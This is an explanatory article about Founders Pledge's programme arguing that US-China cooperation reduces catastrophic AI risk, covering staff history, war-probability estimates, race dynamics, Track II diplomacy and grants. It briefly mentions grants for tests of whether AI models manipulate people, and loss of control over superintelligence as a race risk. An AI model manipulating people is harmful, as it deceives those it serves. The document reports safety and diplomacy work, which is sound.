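# Matt Lerner and Founders Pledge on reducing great-power conflict to lower AI risk

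## Who Matt Lerner is and what he has said

Founders Pledge is a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on how to give away part of what they make from their companies. Its programme on global catastrophic risks (GCRs) covers events that could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. The programme rests on the claim that cooperation between great powers is "a precondition for successfully navigating transformative technology", meaning chiefly advanced AI. The claim comes from Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, an unsigned web page that lists Matt Lerner as Program Lead. An outsider cannot tell from the page whether Lerner wrote the sentence, edited it or inherited it.

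Read literally, "precondition" means that good technical safety research and good domestic regulation would not be enough while the United States and China remain at odds. Founders Pledge supports the claim on that page mostly with examples of cooperation: the arms reductions negotiated during the Cold War, the tracking of large asteroids around the turn of the millennium, and the work rival states are now doing together on pandemic preparedness. These examples help show that rivals can cooperate, but not that AI will go badly if they don't. That second part of the claim is harder to show, and the argument for it comes from research by Lerner's colleagues.

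A great power is a state able to project military and political influence worldwide. For Founders Pledge that mainly means the United States, China and Russia, though its *Great power conflict report* counts India as a likely fourth. Great-power conflict is war between such states, and the entry *Great power conflict* on the Effective Altruism Forum defines it the same way. The forum is the public discussion site of a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Founders Pledge often uses the phrase more loosely to include rivalry short of war, such as arms races and broken-off talks. The difference matters for AI because rivalry could make the technology more dangerous even without a war.

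A risk factor is a condition that makes other catastrophes more likely, whether or not it is a catastrophe itself, much as high blood pressure is a risk factor for stroke. The 2021 great-power report describes great-power conflict as a risk factor, saying that it "plausibly increases the chance" of other bad outcomes. That is a much weaker claim than calling cooperation a precondition, which would mean that success is impossible without it.

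Grantmakers in this field test any problem for neglectedness (how little money it already receives) and tractability (how far extra money would reduce it). The two tests can give opposite results. In its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, Founders Pledge found little philanthropic money aimed at the dangers of technology races between states, but called tractability "the biggest concern" because states have strong reasons to compete.

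### Who wrote what, and when

Lerner took over Founders Pledge's research team in July 2021. He is a quantitative social scientist who had worked as a data scientist and journalist at the World Bank and the Economist, according to his Founders Pledge staff page, *Matt Lerner*. His earlier research included large surveys of entrepreneurs in developing countries and a graduate thesis about direct cash transfers, and he helped develop open-source tools for estimating the returns to education. His background was in development and measurement, and other people were the specialists in war and diplomacy.

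The first of them was Stephen Clare, an applied researcher at Founders Pledge. The Forum's entry credits Clare with the great-power report and dates it to 29 November 2021, four months after Lerner became head of research. Work on a report that size probably began before Lerner took that role, though Founders Pledge gives no start date. Clare then made the argument in a series of Forum posts, starting on 3 February 2022 with *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In a later post, Clare thanked Founders Pledge for supporting the research, and John Halstead and Max Daniel for comments on drafts, but did not thank Lerner by name.

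Clare went on to the Forethought Foundation to work on *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book on the moral importance of future generations, and later to the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Founders Pledge published the unsigned report on transformative technologies jointly with CIGI. The report's stated purpose is to examine MacAskill's claim, made in that book, that most of the risk humanity faces comes from scenarios involving a hot or cold war between great powers. A small group of people, several of whom have worked together, produced much of the literature behind the Program's thesis, so it is less independent than a list of titles would suggest.

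Christian Ruhl joined Founders Pledge in November 2021 from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs think tank, according to Founders Pledge's *Christian Ruhl*. Ruhl had studied international relations at Cambridge and written a dissertation there on Cold War nuclear strategy. On 26 October 2022, Ruhl introduced the GCR Fund, the pool of donated money from which the Program makes grants, in *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*. The announcement promised "a special emphasis on risk pathways through international stability and great power relations". From the start, the Fund's concerns included both autonomous weapons and transformative AI, alongside nuclear war, pandemics and a possible clash between the United States and China over Taiwan.

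Ruhl explained the emphasis on great powers by saying that the Fund's focus on international security was "a current specialty", and expected its expertise to widen as the team grew. So in 2022 the focus came at least partly from what the staff knew best. By 2026 Founders Pledge was presenting great-power cooperation as the single thesis that connected its work on AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

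Ruhl became GCR lead and manager of the Fund, and wrote the Founders Pledge report on Track II diplomacy (unofficial talks between people from rival countries who hold no government post). Ruhl posted a version of it to the Forum on 9 July 2024. According to Coefficient Giving's *Christian Ruhl*, Ruhl moved in June 2025 to Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, to work on biosecurity. However, Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* describes Ruhl as co-lead of the Fund "for 2025 & part of 2026". Ruhl may have continued to help run the Fund after changing jobs, but neither organisation explains the dates.

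The next lead was Libbie Prescott, a molecular biologist by training who had been an American diplomat and had taught at Georgetown University. Founders Pledge introduced her in an undated announcement, *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*. She signed the Program's review of 2025, *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, as GCR Lead, and wrote there that defusing competition between the great powers was "more important now than ever". She did not stay long. FAS's *Elizabeth Prescott* lists her as a director at the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation in Washington, and says she previously managed a philanthropic fund for catastrophic risks.

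Lerner had taken over by July 2026, when Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* page listed him as Program Lead. He was still Managing Director, Research, in November 2026. The Program's other two listed team members were Sammy Martin and Eli Sepulveda. Martin, an applied researcher who joined in 2025, had earlier studied scenarios of conflict involving AI at the Centre on Long-Term Risk. Sepulveda, a research assistant, had been there since October 2024.

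Given this order of events, Lerner probably did not originate the thesis. The Fund's report for 2025 already made nearly the same claim, that "every potentially catastrophic challenge requires international cooperation", and Clare and Ruhl had been building towards it since 2021. But it is fair to hold Lerner responsible for running the research department through almost all of that period and for keeping the great-power focus after he took over the Program.

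### How Lerner thinks about giving

Lerner has no published post, talk or interview about great-power conflict or about competition between the United States and China over AI. His public record on the subject consists of the programme he leads and his Forum comments on related questions, including nuclear war. He states in his Forum profile that his comments there are his own opinions and not those of Founders Pledge, but they show how he decides what deserves funding.

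Lerner has described how Founders Pledge works. Its members sign a legally binding pledge to give. Most of the money it influences is given by members on its advice rather than through its Funds, and many of these grants never become public. Members also give to many organisations that Founders Pledge did not recommend. Because members make the final decision, what they can be persuaded to fund matters a great deal.

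That constraint shapes the research. Replying to a Forum user who had asked about animal welfare, Lerner explained that Founders Pledge sorts its recommendations into three "worldviews": longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority), the welfare of people alive today, and animal welfare. Donors move fairly easily between causes within one worldview. Someone who gives to rare disease research may well come round to malaria, but it is much harder to get them to care a lot more about chickens. As a result, Lerner wrote, the team ranks causes within each worldview and mostly avoids ranking the worldviews against each other. He acknowledged that this might be for better or worse. Founders Pledge had no dedicated animal welfare researcher, partly because it had moved less money in that area, though Lerner was not sure which had caused the other.

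Under this practice, great-power diplomacy has to look better than other ways of preventing catastrophe, such as technical AI safety research or pandemic preparedness, though it does not have to look better than malaria nets. Ruhl had wanted the Fund to have a wider appeal, and designed it also for donors who reject longtermism but want to prevent mass deaths in their own lifetimes.

In another comment, Lerner uses an example to explain leverage, the amount of other people's money that a dollar of effort can redirect. The example compares two interventions, both expensive by the standards of effective altruism. Intervention A saves a life for $100,000. Intervention B saves one for $1 million, but donors love it and spend enormous sums on it. A billion dollars saves 1,000 lives if spent on B and 10,000 if spent on A, so moving it from B to A saves 9,000 more. For the charities most highly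 recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Lerner uses a figure of roughly $5,000 per life, so saving 9,000 lives through them would cost $45 million. Persuading the donors to switch is therefore worth doing if it costs less than $45 million, or about one dollar for every 22 dollars moved.

He then generalises, using as his unit the good that a dollar does when a charity gives it to a poor household. If a shift in spending improves what each dollar does by only a tenth of a unit, and each dollar spent on causing the shift moves a hundred others, then that dollar does ten units of good. This is about the level Founders Pledge claims for its own global health fund. Lerner thought such openings were hard to find, and suggested looking for them in government jobs, large conventional foundations and some kinds of journalism. He also said that Founders Pledge itself does not do this work,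 because it had decided that steering donors towards better charities when it could steer them towards the best would be a kind of drift from its purpose.

Neither comment was about AI or war. The leverage argument broadly applies to diplomacy, since a government's decision about a weapon or a treaty can matter far more than the grant that helped prompt it. But Lerner's calculation is simple because he stipulates the cost of a life on both sides of the comparison and assumes that the money moves. A donor who funds talks between American and Chinese experts has neither number, and may never learn whether the talks changed anything.

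Lerner has said how he would handle that kind of uncertainty, though again in a different setting. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give and assesses the groups that advise them, had declined to recommend Founders Pledge's global health fund as competitive with GiveWell. Lerner called the evaluation thorough but disputed its standard. For grants of $50,000 to $200,000, he argued, it is better to spend time finding the next promising grant than making a precise estimate, even though some estimates will then be wrong. His team calculates cost-effectiveness in nearly every case, but treats the result as indicative and also bases decisions on considerations that are hard to quantify. A funder who insisted on GiveWell's level of confidence would hardly ever pay for unofficial diplomacy. Lerner's approach allows such grants, but makes mistakes harder for outsiders to detect.

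Lerner once wrote a Forum post reviewing the research on lobbying. When another user later cited its estimate that a campaign changes the chance of success by 2.5%, Lerner replied that the figure was illustrative and based on little more than a rough sense of effect sizes from the studies he had read.

Lerner's plainest statement about AI came in a complaint that 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, had narrowed its podcast to concentrate on AI. He wrote that he considered AI critically important but now listened much less, partly because he already thought about it plenty at work. He also no longer shared many episodes with friends outside effective altruism, most of whom were sick of hearing about AI. He thought some of them would happily have listened to three hours on vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later. He most wanted the show to reach decision-makers who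 were not AI specialists or had not yet made up their minds.

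## How rivalry between great powers could make AI more dangerous

In the first of the 2022 Forum posts on great-power conflict, Clare described three ways tension or war between great powers could lead to an existential catastrophe. Even without fighting, tension could make countries less willing to cooperate against other dangers or more willing to race each other. A war could cause the catastrophe directly. It could also weaken humanity, and a second danger could then cause the catastrophe.

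Tense governments would find it harder to agree on limits for dangerous AI systems. Clare pointed out that by 2022 the United States and Russia had reportedly delayed a strong treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human operator. If war came, a government that feared losing might use AI weapons it had barely tested. After a war, a victorious dictatorship might use AI surveillance to find every dissenter and keep power indefinitely. Clare thought permanent dictatorship very unlikely even if a war happens, and estimated the chance at about 1 in 10,000 by multiplying a 1% chance that a totalitarian state takes over the world by a 1% chance that its rule then proves permanent.

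Clare multiplied guesses like these along each route to see which mattered most. In the model, more than 99% of the risk came from future military technology. Clare gave transformative new weapons a better than even chance of arriving this century. Clare put the chance that someone would then use them in a great-power war at 30% to 70%, and the chance that this would cause an existential catastrophe at 0.5% to 25%. These ranges are so wide that, starting from an even chance of new weapons, the low ends multiply to less than 0.1% and the high ends to nearly 9%. Overall, Clare estimated a 1% to 2% chance of existential catastrophe from great-power war by 2100. Several of the academics Clare consulted disliked the model, partly because it ignored feedback, such as new weapons making countries more hostile.

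Clare left tension short of war out of that calculation because its effects were too uncertain to model. Clare thought it might even help in some ways, because divided countries try a wider range of policies, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake, and frightened countries build defences. But tension is the route from rivalry to danger that matters most to the Program's thesis about AI. In its 2021 report, Founders Pledge had traced most of the risk to failed cooperation and to emerging technologies such as advanced AI. That ranking also rested on subjective estimates, and Clare's Forum model, published a few months later, included no estimate for failed cooperation.

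### How likely a great-power war is

Clare's most detailed estimate is a 45% chance of at least one great-power war between 2023 and 2100. He starts from the historical rate of about two such wars per century, or 2% a year. If that rate had still applied after 1945, the chance of 77 years without one would have been 21% (0.98^77), so the long peace could be luck. Nuclear weapons and trade may instead have made war rarer. For that case, Clare assumed the risk was four-fifths lower, at 0.4% a year, which gives a 73% chance of 77 peaceful years.

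Before accounting for the long peace, Clare would put 65% on the first theory, constant risk, and 35% on the second. The peace fits the second theory much better, and updating on it reverses the odds to 35% and 65%. The chance of war over the next 77 years is 79% under the first theory and 27% under the second. Weighting these by the updated odds gives about 45%. Starting with 80% on constant risk would have given 55%, and starting with 40% would have given 35%. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety considered the same question and settled on 23.5%.

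Clare's other figures are harder to reconcile. In the Founders Pledge report, Clare puts the chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War at one in three over 100 years. Clare's first Forum post gives 35% by 2100 for any serious direct war between great powers, and only about 10% for one deadlier than the Second World War. In a profile of great-power conflict for 80,000 Hours, Clare again gives one in three, this time for any great-power war before 2050, but notes that the method behind the 45% figure would give only 22% by that date. "One in three" is therefore not a stable finding, because it refers to three different things. The estimates still support taking the possibility of war seriously, and the argument about AI requires no more precision than that because it doesn't depend on war.

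### Whether an AI race could start a war

In its joint report with CIGI, Founders Pledge turned from war in general to competition over technology. It argues that such competition leads governments to race for military superiority, grow paranoid about their rivals' intentions and build secretive bureaucracies. It examined seven effects on catastrophic risk, in three groups: more war, more accidents, and wider spread of dangerous technologies. It was unsure how large the effects are and whether some of them raise or lower the risk, but judged that fiercer competition probably makes most of them worse.

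The main worry about war is a preventive attack, in which a country strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. Clare's 80,000 Hours profile gives reasons why falling behind in AI might frighten a government enough to attack. The leading country's economy could grow at an unprecedented rate, or that country could learn to track and disable its rival's nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that a country losing the race would have a strong incentive to attack the leader, since this might be its last chance to avoid permanent military inferiority. Some commentators think the loser could knock out the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war, but Goldstein and Salib call this "hotly contested".

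Specialists disagree about how real the danger is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects separate papers on the danger, written for Perry World House and RAND, an American research organisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Founders Pledge made or recommended gifts to the RAND initiative involved, so the collection is not wholly independent of it, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

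One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, argues that AGI will not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, act unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, falling behind is less frightening than Goldstein and Salib suppose, because no one can safely invade a country that can still retaliate. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that this may not matter, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is about to gain a perfect first-strike capability could still attack to prevent it.

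Mueller's point seems more important than Fearon's for judging the risk, though neither provides a probability. Fearon shows that a well-informed government would have less reason to attack, but governments know least about each other during a race.

### Accidents, and whether informed rivals would race

Competition could also lead to an AI accident without an attack. In an example from Founders Pledge's unsigned article *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*, Nation B would like to test its systems carefully, but it suspects that Nation A is about to deploy an unsafe one, so it cuts its own testing to keep up. The same thing can happen if both nations are cautious but each thinks the other is rushing. This is a security dilemma, in which steps that one country takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

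The historical evidence comes from the Cold War. In the 1950s American experts believed that the Soviet Union had built a stockpile of intercontinental missiles, and they pushed for a sprint to catch up. A 1961 intelligence estimate revealed that the Soviets had only four when the sprint began, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet Union made a worse mistake when it took President Nixon's public renunciation of biological weapons for a trick, which was partly why it kept up the largest biological weapons programme in history. Clare adds that Soviet laboratories accidentally released some of the agents, killing dozens of people.

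These cases are good evidence that fear of a rival can produce dangerous technology that neither side needed. They give less support to the remedy Founders Pledge proposes. It argues that more information usually calms a race, because countries that know little prepare for the worst. But the Soviet leaders had been told publicly the truth about American biological weapons and did not believe it.

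Unlike those programmes, in which governments built the missiles and the germs, most advanced AI is built by private companies competing for customers. Founders Pledge acknowledges that a race between companies is already under way. Miles Brundage, in the RAND collection, thinks commercial rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Some of that corner-cutting would continue even if the United States and China were on good terms.

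Formal models give the accident argument some support. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states that must choose between making a military technology safer and doing better in the race for it. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Many people expect a small lead in AI to have this effect.

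A Forum user disputed that anyone would knowingly race. The user was commenting on the condensed version of Founders Pledge's guide to AI risk for donors, which Barnes (2024) posted as *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The user argued that if AI could kill everyone, it would kill its developers too, so a rational and fully informed developer may have no incentive to race dangerously. On this view, the problem is ignorance, since nobody can easily predict what widespread AI will do, and the solution is more research into its effects. Taxes or regulation would be the solution if the problem were a conflict of interest between developers and everyone else.

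This objection is serious, but it leaves out the fear of losing. Suppose two countries each rate a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and domination by the other as a loss of 25. Suppose also that both countries know all the numbers in the table, which are invented.

| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that the rival dominates you | Your expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 2% | 40% | 12 |
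| Only you race | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| Only your rival races | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| Both race | 8% | 40% | 18 |

Racing is better for each country whatever its rival does, so both race and each ends up with a loss of 18 instead of 12, even though neither has misunderstood anything. But if each country rated domination at less than 15, being careful would be the better choice in every case, and the Forum user would be right. The result therefore depends heavily on how leaders compare losing to a rival with losing control of the technology. Hostility between the countries presumably makes losing to a rival look worse.

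It is unclear whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments cannot tell how advanced their rivals are, and that a faster, more open race might shorten this period. Brundage replies that speed makes developers cut corners. Kreps's proposal also depends on rivals being open with each other while they race, which seems hard to achieve.

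### The spread of dangerous technology

The third group of effects concerns who else gets the technology. During the Cold War the number of nuclear warheads rose from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, but few countries had them, because they were expensive and hard to make. By contrast, Goldstein and Salib point out, an AI model is computer code that anyone who has it can copy without limit at no cost. Founders Pledge worries that AI tools for designing biological agents could reach people who would misuse them, particularly if tension stops governments from working together against the threat. Fearon considers the spread of such weapons to individuals and small groups a bigger danger than war between great powers.

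Rivalry could make powerful AI systems spread more widely or less. A government might share them to win allies, which Clare lists as one use of a lead in AI. But it also has a strong reason to guard its best models from thieves, and might do so less carefully in a friendlier world. Rivals can sometimes agree to restrict access to AI even when they agree on little else. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said the two countries will set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists.

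Competition might also speed up technologies that protect people or make wars less destructive. Founders Pledge concludes from long-term trends and expert views that competition is still more likely to make wars deadlier, accidents more common and dangerous tools more widespread. Nuclear weapons complicate that conclusion. They came out of a wartime race and could kill billions, but they are also one of the better explanations for why the great powers have not fought since. Clare accepts that their overall effect on existential risk is ambiguous.

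### Whether a secure American lead would be safer

Many people in American AI policy would instead conclude that the United States should win the race by a wide margin. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for export controls in early 2025, saying that keeping millions of advanced chips from China could leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful models. Because AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead might then become a lasting one. A democracy would set the rules, and with no rival close behind, it could take the time to be careful.

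Game theory partly supports this view. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of international technology races, a country that is far behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. The danger comes from a bitter rival that is only slightly behind, because it will cut corners on safety for a chance to overtake the leader. The shared risk falls if that rival catches up. A narrow lead over a hostile China could therefore be more dangerous than no lead, though a wide lead may be safe.

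Critics reply that trying to get the wide lead creates the danger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from the assumptions that might persuade the United States to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They include that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first. But if Chinese leaders believe the same things, they cannot let the United States win. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would make both great-power war and loss of control over AI more likely.

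The critics' argument is stronger while the lead is still narrow, because a country has to pass through that stage to gain a wide lead, and that is when its rival is close, frightened and most willing to gamble. But they need to answer a problem that Clare raised. If a peaceful country holds back to reduce tension, it may make war less likely but also make a worse government more likely to win any war that happens. Clare thought permanent domination by such a government was so improbable that this effect hardly mattered. Someone who expects AI to make domination easier will worry about it more.

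### What reducing rivalry would be worth

Some invented numbers illustrate what is at stake for a donor. Suppose there is a 50% chance of severe rivalry between the great powers, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 6% with it and 3% without it. The total risk is then half of 6% plus half of 3%, or 4.5%.

Suppose diplomacy cuts the chance of severe rivalry from 50% to 49%. The total risk then falls by 0.03 percentage points, to 4.47%. Even this small reduction might be worth a lot of money, because an AI catastrophe could kill billions of people. Ending severe rivalry altogether would bring the risk down to 3%, leaving two-thirds of the danger in place.

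Even this small gain depends on rivalry causing the extra risk. That risk might instead come from how powerful AI turns out to be, if very powerful AI both frightens governments into rivalry and is harder to control. The risk would still be 6% with rivalry and 3% without it, but improving relations would not make the AI easier to control, so the total risk would stay at 4.5%. If rivalry caused a third of the difference, the gain would be 0.01 points.

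The Cold War cases and the formal models are reasons to think that rivalry causes some of the extra danger from AI, but no one has measured how much. Clare takes the danger seriously but guessed in the 80,000 Hours profile that reducing the chance of conflict is at least 10 times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biotechnology catastrophe, by the same amount. Lower tension would reduce five risks at once, including AI, but that makes up only half the difference. Clare advised most people to work on one of the specific risks, making an exception for anyone whose skills would let them achieve two or three times as much on great-power war, and added that this rough calculation could easily be wrong.

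## What Founders Pledge pays for

Founders Pledge has no power over governments, so its great-power work consists largely of paying for conversations among experts and retired officials from rival countries. They meet for a few days, then go home and tell people in government what they heard. In Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, Ruhl explained why this might reduce risk, drawing on histories of such meetings and on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers. Ruhl thanked Lerner, among others, for input on the project.

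### How a dialogue is supposed to reduce risk

The organiser, typically a think tank, invites people who can reach decision-makers, such as former officials, eminent scientists and retired generals. Some dialogues also include serving officials, which makes them "Track 1.5". Ruhl finds this distinction of little use for China, because Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission and have close ties to the state.

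Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the formal sessions. They may speak more candidly over coffee or dinner, and several people told Ruhl that evening drinks were especially useful. Ruhl therefore defends paying for good hotels and business-class flights, which also help attract senior people. A session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000.

Participants exchange information about what their countries can do and intend to do. They may agree on definitions, as Brookings and Tsinghua University did for terms such as "autonomy" in their dialogue on military AI. An official may ask a participant to suggest an idea and see how the other side reacts, which avoids an embarrassing public refusal. Participants also reveal information unintentionally. If the Chinese delegation ignores its most distinguished AI safety scientist, the Americans learn something about how much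 influence that scientist has at home.

Afterwards the participants brief their governments. Both sides expect this, and some participants may be there to collect intelligence. Ruhl sees this as partly an advantage, because a reassuring message sent through a spy reaches the government faster. Analysts can then check what they hear against other evidence, such as satellite images or shipments of computer chips. If they conclude that the rival is less hostile or less advanced than they feared, their government has less reason to rush.

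Ruhl puts the most weight on a different benefit, getting busy officials in several countries to notice a danger at all. A foundation can pay for lobbying and research in Washington but can hardly do so in Beijing, and a dialogue is one of the few ways to reach officials there. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that foreign scientists had surprising influence in the Soviet Union because power was so concentrated. Once they and their Soviet colleagues had convinced the general secretary, opponents in the military could not easily block them. Power in China is also highly concentrated, but Ruhl warns against assuming the same approach will work there.

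Ruhl also imagines how these contacts might help in an AI crisis. One country's intelligence agencies see that a rival has amassed a lot of computing power and suspect that it is about to train a transformative AI system. The country's scientists ask counterparts they met through a dialogue about it. If the counterparts reply that the training run may be unsafe, the worried government can raise the alarm and press for a pause. That is a lot to expect of the counterparts, who would be telling a foreign rival about one of their own country's most sensitive projects.

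### Where the chain can break

Ruhl advises against funding dialogues whose participants cannot reach anyone in power, because they have little effect on policy. Even a well-connected dialogue can do harm. Participants may exaggerate their country's weapons and so make the other side race harder. Clumsy unofficial talks can interfere with official ones. Governments may also see the meetings as foreign propaganda. A Reagan administration official described people in Pugwash, a Cold War series of meetings between scientists, as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse".

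Organisers can reduce these dangers by demanding evidence for claims, questioning participants afterwards and keeping their governments informed. None of that helps if the two countries understand each other but want incompatible things. More accurate information might confirm that a rival is as dangerous as it looked. Ruhl accepts this but argues that a government that cares about safety is still better off knowing.

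### The evidence that dialogues work

Ruhl's best historical example is the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell secret tests from earthquakes, and the Soviets objected. Scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed seismic detectors instead. The two governments never used the detectors, but President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission both credited the idea with helping break the deadlock.

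A more recent case includes almost every step in the chain. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former Pentagon policymaker told Ruhl that Chinese officials raised this fear in unofficial dialogues with American institutions. The Pentagon's leaders heard of it and called their Chinese counterparts to say no attack was coming. If this account is right, a few dialogues helped calm a dangerous misunderstanding between nuclear powers. However, the part about the dialogues comes from a single anonymous interview.

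The statistical evidence is weaker. One study of conflict mediation found that combining official and unofficial talks was about 1.2 times as effective as official talks alone. Ruhl gives this little weight, because countries in milder disputes may be more willing to accept several kinds of talks. Many organisers also cite psychological research linking contact between groups to less prejudice. Ruhl does not rely on it, because rival states may have real conflicts of interest that friendship between delegates would not remove.

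Ruhl says the report only partly validates its theories. The cases are mostly successes, and organisers have an interest in claiming credit for them. To estimate how often a dialogue works, someone would also have to count the meetings that changed nothing.

### Hotlines

In the 2020 scare, the Pentagon still needed an official hotline to deliver its reassurance. Ruhl has studied these crisis hotlines for Founders Pledge. They are meant to let leaders correct a misunderstanding before either side acts on it, which could matter after an AI accident that looked like an attack. But the military hotlines between Washington and Beijing are "notoriously unreliable" and may close when tension is highest. Ruhl sees personal contacts made at dialogues as a backup. The Fund says it might also pay for new crisis communications technology, though better equipment would not help if one side chose not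 to answer.

### Who received the money before 2025

Founders Pledge makes grants from the GCR Fund and advises its members. It also advises outside philanthropists who pay recipients themselves. The table combines Ruhl's list with grants listed in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* and *Reducing global risks*.

| Recipient and project | Date | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
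| Pacific Forum, US-China nuclear dialogues | September 2023 | $200,000 | Outside donors, on Founders Pledge's advice |
| Carnegie Endowment, "Averting Armageddon", partly for dialogues | January 2024 | $2,504,000 | Outside donors, on Founders Pledge's advice |
| Brookings, US-China AI dialogue | By July 2024 | $100,000 | Not specified |
| Carnegie China, US-China dialogue | By July 2024 | $100,000 | Not specified |
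| INHR and CACDA, US-China session on AI and biological risks | By July 2024 | €115,000 | The Fund |
| National Academy of Sciences, Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks | 2024 | $429,000 | The Fund |
| Carnegie Endowment, US-China AI competition | From December 2024 | $300,000 | The Fund and a group of donors, split not specified |

Founders Pledge helped to invent the Conclave. By 2024 so many groups were running dialogues that several had invited the same leading Chinese AI experts to discuss similar topics, while other subjects had no forum. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* describes a meeting, held in Washington twice a year, that is meant to fix this. Dialogue organisers, their funders and American officials compare what they have heard and decide what to cover next, without breaking the confidentiality of each dialogue. This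 addresses a weakness in Ruhl's chain, because an official who hears the same claim from three separate dialogues has better grounds for believing it, provided that the Chinese side has not coordinated the message.

The Carnegie Endowment's project is the closest to the Program's thesis about AI. It deals directly with the catastrophic risks of competition between the United States and China. Its staff planned to hold unofficial dialogues on frontier AI and to work with AI companies and American officials so that any large government partnership with the companies would include safety from the start. Founders Pledge worried about a November 2024 report to Congress that called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

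### The 2025 grants

In 2025 the Fund granted $1,676,315 to ten projects, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. About $930,000 of it went to six projects on diplomacy:

- Pacific Forum received $250,000 for a new nuclear dialogue between the United States, China and Russia.
- The Center for a New American Security received $250,000 for talks on AI governance with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make much of the equipment that advanced AI needs.
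- INHR received $200,000 for dialogues between American, Chinese and other experts on advanced AI and its overlap with biosecurity.
- The Institute for Security and Technology received $140,000 to plan US-China talks on AGI and superintelligence that would appeal to the Trump administration.
- The Hoover Institution received $50,000 to help Brookings bring the results of its US-China AI dialogues to more American officials.
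- Inter Mediate received about $40,000 for backchannel work among nuclear powers.

The largest grant of the year, $400,000, paid for research on how to end a nuclear war. The remaining three grants totaled about $350,000 and supported AI journalism, a government placement in AI and biosecurity, and AI training for arms control specialists. Only the INHR, Institute for Security and Technology and Hoover grants were mainly about AI talks between the United States and China. These grants totaled $390,000, or 23% of the money the Fund granted that year.

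The Program took in $10.8 million in 2025, including money for a separate long-term investment fund and direct gifts from members, and supported 15 grantees. The Fund itself received about $8.3 million and still had almost $7.5 million on 3 December. Founders Pledge said that much of the money had arrived late in the year and that it would spend most of it in the coming quarters.

That balance matters for the claim that the field is neglected. Founders Pledge estimates that all philanthropic funding for backchannel diplomacy involving the United States comes to $1 million to $4 million a year. The Fund's unspent money could have covered nearly two years of that, even at the top of the range. Excluding the talks among American allies, the Fund's diplomacy grants for 2025 came to about $680,000, which would be between a sixth and two-thirds of the total. A field this small may well have good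 projects that lack money, but it may also have few organisers able to bring the right people together.

The estimate also depends on what counts as backchannel diplomacy. In 2025 Founders Pledge helped start a consortium of funders concerned with nuclear weapons. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists $5.44 million for 12 projects. Other members of the consortium paid $385,000 for work at Perry World House on confidence-building measures between the United States and China (steps, such as incident agreements, that make war by mistake less likely). That work has much the same purpose as a dialogue, whether or not the Program's estimate includes it.

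### The AI grants of early 2026

In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge made five grants on frontier AI, totaling about $1.16 million. None paid for talks between rival powers. Sammy Martin explained the choices in Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

Three of the grants were for testing AI models. FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to develop tests that the European Union's AI Office could use to check whether models manipulate people. The Office was to gain enforcement powers in August and lacked the means to measure this risk. The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard that makes test results comparable. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and media work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, received $301,600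 to coordinate about 130 organisations working on AI and biosecurity policy. The Founders Pledge community contributed $100,000 to each of the FAR.AI and Apart Research grants, and the Fund supplied the rest of the total.

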